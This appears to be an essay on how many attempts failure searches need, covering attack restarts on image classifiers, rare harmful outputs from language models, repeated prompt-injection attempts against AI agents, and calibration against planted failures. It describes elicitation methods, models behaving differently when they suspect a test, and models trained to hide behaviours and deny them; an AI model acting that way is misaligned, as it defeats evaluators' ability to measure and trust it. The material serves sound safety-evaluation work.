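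Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, stress that an attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and that the bound can be arbitrarily loose. A lower bound requires a proof, which most networks don't have. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, mention an MNIST network with a proven worst-case accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures.

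### A hundred thousand starts without an outlier

Madry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets close to the worst image in the region. They took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each image they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for a normally trained network and for one with adversarial training, which means training on the images that PGD finds.

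The PGD runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the region. But the losses at these maxima were similar, with no extreme outliers. Madry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find maxima with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

By the rule of three, if 100,000 runs on an image find no outlier, the chance that a run ends at one is at most about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. The limit rises to about 6 in 100,000 if it must hold for all 20 combinations of image and network at once. These are small shares of the starting points, but because the region has 784 dimensions, a box can be wide in every dimension and still fill a tiny share of it. A box that spans 98.6% of every pixel's range fills only about 1.6 in 100,000 of the region, and 100,000 random starts would all miss it about one time in five.

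The experiment also covers only five images from each dataset. Even if these were a random sample, finding no outliers in any of them would be compatible with up to 45% of images having some. Madry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist, but argue that they would be hard to find with gradient methods.

The paper's accuracy figures show that restarts can matter even when losses are concentrated. The adversarially trained MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 91.8% after one attack run of 100 steps, and to 89.3% after 20 such runs. A single run therefore missed about a quarter of the images on which 20 runs could fool the network. When an image is already close to being misclassified, a small difference in loss is enough to change the label.

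Later attacks mostly supported the original estimates for adversarially trained networks. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. This overestimate of 3 percentage points was small compared with those other researchers found when they tested a different kind of defence.

### From 70.6% to 5.0%

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a classifier to give similar raw scores, called logits, to both images in a pair. They reported that this raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that take less computation and don't need adversarial examples: clean logit pairing, which pairs ordinary images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large scores.

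Mosbach and colleagues tested all three. They trained their own networks for the two methods that need less compute, because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. Each test used 1,000 images, and the table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Network | Default settings, one run | Stronger settings, one run | Stronger settings, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
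| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

"Many runs" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The stronger settings used more and larger steps. On MNIST, the number of steps rose from 40 to 200 and the step size from 2.55 to 50, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

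Restarts therefore explain only part of the drop from 70.6% to 5.0%. Taking more and larger steps accounts for 31.6 points, and the other 9,999 runs account for 34.0. The table doesn't show the separate effects of step size and number of steps, and the split between settings and restarts might have been different if the restarts had come first. The stronger settings took five times as many steps, and the restarts multiplied that by 10,000. On CIFAR-10, better settings accounted for 20 of the 25.3 points.

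Restarts helped because logit squeezing and clean logit pairing distort the loss surface. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around an image in two random directions, they found many local maxima where a gradient search can get stuck. They also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on individual images. With ten labels, a loss of at least −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, guarantees a wrong label, because the correct label then has a probability of at most 0.1 and some other label has at least as much. For some images, only a small share of runs reached that loss, so the defence had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

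On the logit-squeezed MNIST network, each tenfold increase in runs reduced the number of surviving images by about 40% on average. A wide spread of hit probabilities produces this kind of slow decline. Fifty of the 1,000 images survived all 10,000 runs, and we can't tell from the attack whether they have adversarial examples.

The two studies are compatible because they used different networks. Whether losses are concentrated depends on the network and how it was trained, so a tester can't assume that a new system's losses will be. Even on the adversarially trained MNIST network, 10,000 runs fooled the network on 47 more images than one run did.

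### When accuracy stops falling

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reported 57.4% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network under a single PGD run of 20 steps. Lengthening the run to 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 57.2%, but restarts could still find more misclassifications. When Mosbach made 1,000 runs of 100 steps on 1,000 of the test images, accuracy dropped to 52.9%. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

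Other researchers increased the number of restarts and saw little change. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that the accuracy of a logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 network levelled off at nine restarts. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found no significant change with ten. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) tried up to 100 restarts on ImageNet and describes its networks as quite robust to them.

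A plateau after a few runs is weak evidence that more runs would find little, however. Suppose 20% of the images have adversarial examples that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding. Going from one run to five would lower the measured accuracy by 0.08 points, which is less than one image in a test of 1,000. Ten thousand runs would lower it by almost the full 20 points.

Accuracy can stay stable under restarts because the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as in Goodfellow's counterexample to the CLEVER score, so new starts don't help the search. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) interprets stable accuracy as a sign that its defence does not mask (hide) useful gradients, but masking could produce the same result.

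Even when extra restarts lower accuracy only slightly, a stronger attack can lower it much further, as happened with the defence in *ME-Net* (2019). This defence randomly masks pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. *ME-Net* tested 10, 20 and 50 restarts and found that more restarts could lower accuracy by a few percentage points. It reported 52.8% accuracy for the version with adversarial training, but Croce and Hein reduced this to 26.3%. One of their attacks reached 30.1% in a single run, averaging 20 gradients at each step to cancel out the randomness.

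Randomized classifiers also make successful attacks harder to count. If a classifier mislabels an unaltered image 2% of the time, it will make at least one mistake in 50 tries about 64% of the time, even without an attack. Counting an attack as successful after one mistake in 50 runs would therefore overstate how often attacks succeed. Croce and Hein instead classified each adversarial image five times and averaged the results.

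### Different searches instead of more copies of one

Croce and Hein blame many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and its usual loss. When a classifier is almost certain of the correct label, the computer rounds the gradient of that loss to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and a new start usually has the same problem. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of its answers.

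Their version of PGD, APGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. They also propose a loss that divides the gap between the correct label's score and the best other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. A targeted variant uses a similar ratio to push the image towards one chosen wrong label. Their AutoAttack package combines APGD with two existing attacks.

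| Search | What it tries to find | Runs per image | Largest shortfall against the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | The highest loss | 1 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD | A chosen wrong label | 9, one per label | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that gives a chosen wrong label | 9, one per label | 59 points |
| Square Attack | A wrong label, without using gradients | 1, up to 5,000 queries | 70 points |

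The last column shows the risk of using only one kind of search. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 89.5%, while targeted APGD reduced it to zero.

The earlier formula explains why mixing searches helps. Suppose search A succeeds with probability 0.3 per run, but only on half the images, and search B succeeds with the same probability only on the other half. Ten runs of A would all fail on about 51% of the images, whereas five runs of A and five of B would all fail on about 17%.

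Croce and Hein compared random restarts with attacks aimed at different target labels. Outside MNIST, targeting nine labels lowered accuracy more than five random restarts did in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack size, by as much as 12.5 points. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack because it had nearly twice as many runs. On MNIST, restarts usually did better.

They then ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with published defences. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points. The developers of the remaining network had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure. On the network from Hendrycks and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.9% on the full test set, which is within sampling error of the 52.9% from 1,000 PGD runs. AutoAttack needs at most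 about 9,700 passes through the network per image, compared with 200,000 for those runs.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the most relevant of the four for a black-box tester. It starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image, then repeatedly changes the colour of a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to a wrong label. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The search uses only the classifier's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

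On the logit-squeezed MNIST network, one Square Attack run of at most 20,000 queries reduced accuracy to 2.6%. The 10,000 PGD runs had used two million gradients per image to reach 5.0%. Having gradients mattered less here than making suitable moves. SPSA, which also does without the network's own gradients and instead estimates slopes from random nearby points, left accuracy at 54.1% with about 1.6 million samples per image. Square Attack did worse than repeated PGD on the logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 network, where it left accuracy at 7.2% and 100 PGD runs had left it at 1.7%.

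The largest differences came from an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist image changes with a limit on how much each pixel could change. They had also reported good accuracy against changes limited by straight-line distance from the original image, even at a distance of 4.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested much shorter distances.

| Maximum distance | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
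|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At a distance of 2.0, increasing the number of PGD runs from 10 to 100 reduced the number of images that survived the attack by about 11%. If each further tenfold increase had the same effect, PGD would need trillions of runs to match one run of Square Attack, which made at most 10,000 queries.

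Restarting a good search can still find more adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each on the MNIST network with its original pixel limits, which reduced its accuracy to 88.25%. The single run of 5,000 queries in AutoAttack had reduced it to 88.56%, so 200 times as many queries lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points more.

Researchers have also varied individual parts of the search. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) draw the step size at random. They report better results than ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation and no restarts. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, places new starts half as far from the original image as the best adversarial example so far. This concentrates the search where it can still improve, but makes the starts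 depend on earlier runs.

### How many restarts evaluations use now

AutoAttack has become a common standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences, and proposes choosing the mix of attacks automatically. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs AutoAttack alongside PGD and one other attack.

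Recent evaluations that use PGD or APGD still run the attack only a few times per image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses PGD with three restarts of 20 steps each, and states that PGD with these settings is widely regarded as a strong benchmark.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses five runs at each of two step sizes, and tests on 20 networks whether the number of restarts matters. The rankings from one restart and from five had a correlation above 0.97. This supports using few restarts to compare networks, but the ranking could stay the same even if every network were much less robust than measured. A check that stops at five restarts is also unlikely to reveal failures that only one run in 1,000 would find.

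In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity used one restart for most networks and five for those from RobustBench, without explaining either number. Their results again show how much the choice of loss matters. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with the usual loss lowered accuracy to 70.28% in 272 seconds. Starting with the usual loss, then switching to the ratio loss after a few extra steps to choose a direction, lowered accuracy to 67.44% in almost the same time. Targeted APGD took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.29%.

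## Repeated attempts on language models and forecasts of rare behaviour

An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, but a language model's answer to the same query usually varies, because the model draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from a probability distribution. Whether a tester finds a harmful answer therefore depends on chance both in which query they ask and in which answer the model gives.

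Suppose a model fails in 1 answer in 2,000, averaged over all queries. The failures might all come from 0.1% of queries, each of which makes the model fail half the time, or every query might have the same 1-in-2,000 failure rate. Asking 10,000 random queries once each has a 99.3% chance of revealing a failure in both cases. Asking one random query 10,000 times has the same chance if all queries are alike, but only a 0.1% chance if the failures come from 0.1% of queries. For a fixed number of answers, asking a new random query each time is always at least as likely to reveal a failure as repeating queries.

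But a tester who only asks new queries can't tell how the failures are distributed. To learn whether a failing query fails half the time or once in 2,000 answers, the tester has to ask it many times. Including rarer types of query therefore takes more queries, and measuring a smaller θ takes more answers per query. By the rule of three, a test needs about 3,000 queries to include a type that makes up 0.1% of queries, and about 30,000 answers to the same query to see an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

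### Ten thousand answers to each query

Angell and colleagues used most of their budget to sample repeated answers to the same requests. They gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests refusals. They first recorded one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely token at every step. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and had another model grade them for harm.

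| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest-token answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful answers to more of them. This can happen when one model gives harmful answers fairly often to a few requests and the other gives them very rarely to many requests. A ranking based on one answer per request may therefore be wrong for a service that answers the same question thousands of times.

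Requests that never produced a harmful answer aren't necessarily safe. After 10,000 samples without one, the probability θ of a harmful answer could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300 harmful answers if users made the request a million times.

Errors by the grader matter more as samples accumulate. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests that never produce a harmful answer would still appear to fail at least once in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Their grader can't have had a uniform error rate that high, because Olmo-3-7B would then have scored at least 63% instead of 17.9%. But the grader might make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others', so a tester should read the answers behind the rarest hits.

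### Importance sampling with an altered model

Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often. With k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the proposal, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q is the probability that the proposal does. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

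For example, suppose there is only one possible harmful answer. The original model gives it once in 10,000 samples and the proposal gives it 20% of the time, so its weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Of 500 answers from the proposal, about 100 will be the harmful one, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of 9%. Getting the same precision from the original model would take about 1.25 million answers, and 500 answers from it would have a 95% chance of not including the harmful one at all.

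The real saving is much smaller, at 10 to 20 times, because weights vary widely among harmful answers. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so it can become very large or very small over a long answer, and a few answers may then dominate the average.

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by shifting the original model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more likely. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they blend the shifted model's probabilities with the original's. They can also let the original model write everything after the first few tokens, which makes the probability ratio exactly 1 for each later token. They chose the strength of the shift, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of the requests, then kept those settings for all requests.

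With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked on 20 harmless queries that could lead a model to flatter the user and 20 that could lead it to invent facts. The method helped most when the behaviour was rarest.

This comparison can't check the smallest estimates, because it leaves out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. That is 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. For one request to Phi-4, the method put the probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, and I wouldn't put much weight on a figure like that. If the proposal almost never gives some kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the problem. The method also needs the model's weights, so a black-box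 tester can't use it.

### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. These were ordinary rewordings, not attacks, but they often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 1.3 in 10 million for the original wording to 28% for the worst rewording.

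If those estimates are right, getting a harmful answer to the original wording with 95% probability would take about 23 million samples. Sampling ten answers to each of the 25 rewordings, 250 in total, would produce a harmful answer with at least 96% probability. This is a single example, chosen as the worst of 25 wordings, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

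They also used the estimates to forecast the risk from new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Estimating F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings gave accurate forecasts for the other 70%.

That test is easier than it sounds because nearly all the "unseen" queries are new wordings of familiar requests. Each request has 25 rewordings divided at random, so nearly every request has some on both sides. If F is just the share observed in the test, the forecast is zero for any τ above the highest value observed. Forecasting worse behaviour requires an assumption about the tail.

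### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues make such an assumption, taken from extreme value theory. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw m queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The share of queries at or above the i-th highest is about i/m.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share) = aψ + b.
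5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints the sign of b the wrong way round.)
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest p by the same factor. Suppose that the tenth-highest p among 1,000 queries is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% then multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. (This example uses two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic simple.) The forecast for the highest p is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, among 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to fail about once in 60 answers, even though no query in the test failed more than once in 10,000.

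They tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic, and for each query they measured the probability p that each of four Claude models would reply with one particular sentence of harmful information. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among as many as 90,000 queries and the chance of at least one failure among as many as 500,000. The table compares these forecasts with those from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

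| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the highest p among n queries | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| How often that forecast was too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 orders of magnitude | 3.7 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one failure | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 |

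The bell curve does worse because its shape depends mostly on typical queries, which contribute little to the risk. It also tends to underestimate the risk, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% in the wider set of tests. If that wider set is the one that had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the remaining 28% of its forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually accurate but sometimes very wrong, and a tester with a single evaluation set can't tell whether their forecast is one of the bad ones. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it.

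The probability of one fixed sentence is also only a proxy for the real risk, because an attacker would accept the same information in other words. Calculating it takes little compute, since it needs only one pass through the model. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries per topic, or at least a million answers per topic, and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

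Forecasts can also help divide a search budget. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model for writing test queries with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts correctly identified the better use of the budget in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the better option. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

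All these forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's replies. They extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set, while a popular model answers billions of queries. A type of query that never came up in the test can make the forecast wrong, just as the isolated basin made estimates of a ceiling wrong.

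Even identical queries aren't enough if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic, their developer, says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

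### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already tried to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. They had the model always choose the most likely token, so that its choice wasn't random, and estimated how often a random input makes one particular token the most likely. These probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

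Each method had a budget of 65,536 calls to the model. With that budget, plain sampling would produce a 1-in-100,000 token only about half the time, and would almost never produce a 1-in-a-billion one. Finding the true probabilities took about 4.3 billion random inputs, which was possible only because the models were tiny, with one to four layers. Even with that many inputs, a 1-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times.

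One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the token and then weighting them. Another method split each of the model's internal activations into two parts, treated as independent, and recombined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did better overall.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both importance sampling and the recombination method. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input that produces the token, so importance sampling returns zero. Wu and Hilton handled these zeros by rescaling the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in a real test. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events, because the two parts it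 recombines aren't independent.

Parulekar and Liu instead apply multilevel splitting to the internal activations. Whether this is better depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalised. Wu and Hilton's measure assigns a penalty of q/p − ln(q/p) − 1 for estimating p when the true probability is q. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalised much more, the recombination method could do better because its estimates tend to be high. Parulekar and Liu's own measure allows the tester to set the relative penalties and keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite.

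Newer methods look for rare answers to a fixed query. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model but puts more effort into partial answers that look promising, much as splitting copies its surviving runs. Promising starts are hard to recognise, however. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a behaviour has probability μ, ordinary sampling gives only one example per 1/μ answers, so training a network to recognise the behaviour is itself a rare-event problem.

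Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than black-box methods. The talk gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If none of the test queries suggests that date, θ is zero and no number of samples will reveal the behaviour. Examining the model's internals might reveal the condition, but no method can yet do this reliably for large models.

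### One attempt, ten or a hundred

Some developers now publish how attackers' success rate grows with the number of attempts in system cards, the reports they release with new models. They do this mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads.

The table compares some of these results with what the formula 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ would give if every attempt had the same chance of success. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which uses a newer benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the first two rows.

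| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in n attempts | Formula with a single θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |

The formula overshoots because some situations are much easier to attack than others. This variation also produces the power law in average success. For Opus 4.5, the share of attacks still failing falls from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37.0% after 100. That corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.25, within the range Schaeffer and colleagues found.

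The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor predictor of how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Given only GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% rate for one attempt, the rate for 15 attempts could be anywhere from 3.1%, if attacks always succeed in the same few situations, to 38%, if they are equally likely to succeed in every situation.

The Opus 5 system card also shows how much the percentage of attempts that succeed can differ from the percentage of scenarios that fail at least once. In its coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. When the model used extended thinking, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios failed at least once. If θ had been the same in every scenario, about 27 would have failed. The two measures can also give opposite rankings. In tests where Opus 4.8 operated a computer, 7.14% of attempts succeeded with extended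 thinking and 6.21% without it, but the model failed in 7 of 14 scenarios with extended thinking and 9 without it.

Results of zero need the same care. In the browser test, no attack succeeded in 129 environments with ten attempts each when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. Attempts in the same environment are clearly linked, because without the safeguards, all of the roughly 48 successes against Opus 5 with extended thinking occurred in 11 environments. Counting environments rather than attempts, the result is compatible with attacks succeeding within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of similar environments. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would instead give an upper limit of about 0.23% on the success rate per attempt.

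Companies differ in how they report repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared documents developers had published by mid-2026. Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks in its GPT-5.5 card, and neither Google nor Meta showed results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 card lists low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

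### Attackers who learn from failed attempts

The figures for 15 attempts come from a fixed list of 1,130 attacks, which the benchmark's developers selected for working on several models. The benchmark builds on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Dziemian (2026) reports that every model failed at least once.

Anthropic warns that fixed lists of attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks but fail against new ones. Its coding and computer-use tests therefore use an attacker that improves with experience. For the coding test, the attacker practised on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios before attacking the new model. Anthropic considers these conditions generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually can't practise on their target and risk detection with each attempt.

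As with other guided searches, only a whole campaign that starts from scratch counts as an independent run. A campaign of 200 failed attempts is therefore one failed run, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a campaign success rate of up to 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 independent campaigns without a success.

Attackers who adapt can also do far better than a first attempt suggests. In tests of GPT-5.2 by the security firm Promptfoo, success rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations of several turns, as VentureBeat reported in an article on Claude Opus 4.6. At the baseline rate, it would take about 35 independent attempts to have a 78.5% chance of at least one success.

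After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts to attack it, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that this gives no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of further attempts of the same kind below 0.05%, but it gives no limit for a different kind of attacker.

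## Setting and reporting a restart budget for a failure search

A tester can't measure the hit probability of a failure nobody has found. They can run the same search on failures they already know about, or have planted on purpose, and use the results to set a budget:

1. Define the failure, the starting distribution and what one run consists of.
2. Choose a tolerable miss probability.
3. Run the search many times on systems with known or planted failures, and count the hits.
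4. For each possible number of runs, average the miss probability over the kinds of failure.
5. Fix the number of runs and the stopping rule before testing the real system.
6. Run the search, check every apparent failure, and report the result together with the calibration data.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI refund agent ever pays out more than $500 without a manager's approval. The payment log shows whether this happened. Each run starts from a randomly generated customer message. The search rewrites the message up to 20 times, keeping any change that brings the agent closer to paying. The company will accept a 5% chance of missing a failure that exists.

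If the system behaves randomly, the tester also has to decide how often to repeat each input. In *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software*, Weiss, Amram and colleagues (2025) searched for 17 planted timing bugs. Their random search executed each input 30 times, so a budget of 3,900 executions covered only 130 inputs. They repeated every search 50 times, then re-ran the best inputs far beyond the budget to get failure rates that didn't depend on luck.

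### Calibrating on planted failures

The company's engineers make three altered copies of the agent, each breaking the limit in a different kind of situation. In 10,000 runs on each copy, the search finds the failure 1,000 times, 100 times and 10 times, so the hit probabilities are about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

The counts also give the miss probability directly. If h of N calibration runs hit, the share of all possible sets of n runs that contain no hit is

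C(N − h, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This works for any n up to N, so a tester who expects to need 3,000 runs should make at least 3,000 calibration runs on each copy.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured hit rates like these for language models. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for one country's interests, into 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They repeated this 16 times per model for each set of tools.

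With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of investigations succeeded. A tester who used that average as θ would plan seven investigations to keep the probability of a miss below 5%. But the investigator found one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. At that rate, all seven investigations would miss it 64% of the time.

When the investigator could also make the model continue from opening phrases written by another model, it found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. A calibration is therefore valid only for the search that produced it. Sixteen attempts are also too few to measure a low rate, since one success in 16 is compatible with a θ from 0.2% to 30%.

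### From three hit probabilities to one budget

The company believes that if the refund agent has a failure, it is equally likely to be any of the three kinds. Their mean hit probability is 0.037, for which the fixed-θ formula gives 80 runs for a 5% miss probability. The actual miss probability after 80 runs, averaged over the three kinds, is much higher.

| Runs | Miss, θ = 0.1 | Miss, θ = 0.01 | Miss, θ = 0.001 | Average miss |
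|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.02% | 45% | 92% | 46% |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 5% | 74% | 26% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 12% |
| 1,897 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 15% | 5% |
| 3,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5% | 1.7% |

The easiest kind contributes 90% of the mean hit probability but almost none of the misses.

Reducing the average miss probability to 5% takes 1,897 runs, but a search of that length still misses the hardest kind 15% of the time. The company chooses 3,000 runs, which reduces the miss probability for the hardest kind to 5%. The average then stays at or below 5% even if the three kinds aren't equally likely.

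The calibration is uncertain. Ten hits in 10,000 runs are compatible with θ between about 0.0005 and 0.0018, so the number of runs needed for a 5% average miss could range from about 1,000 to 4,000.

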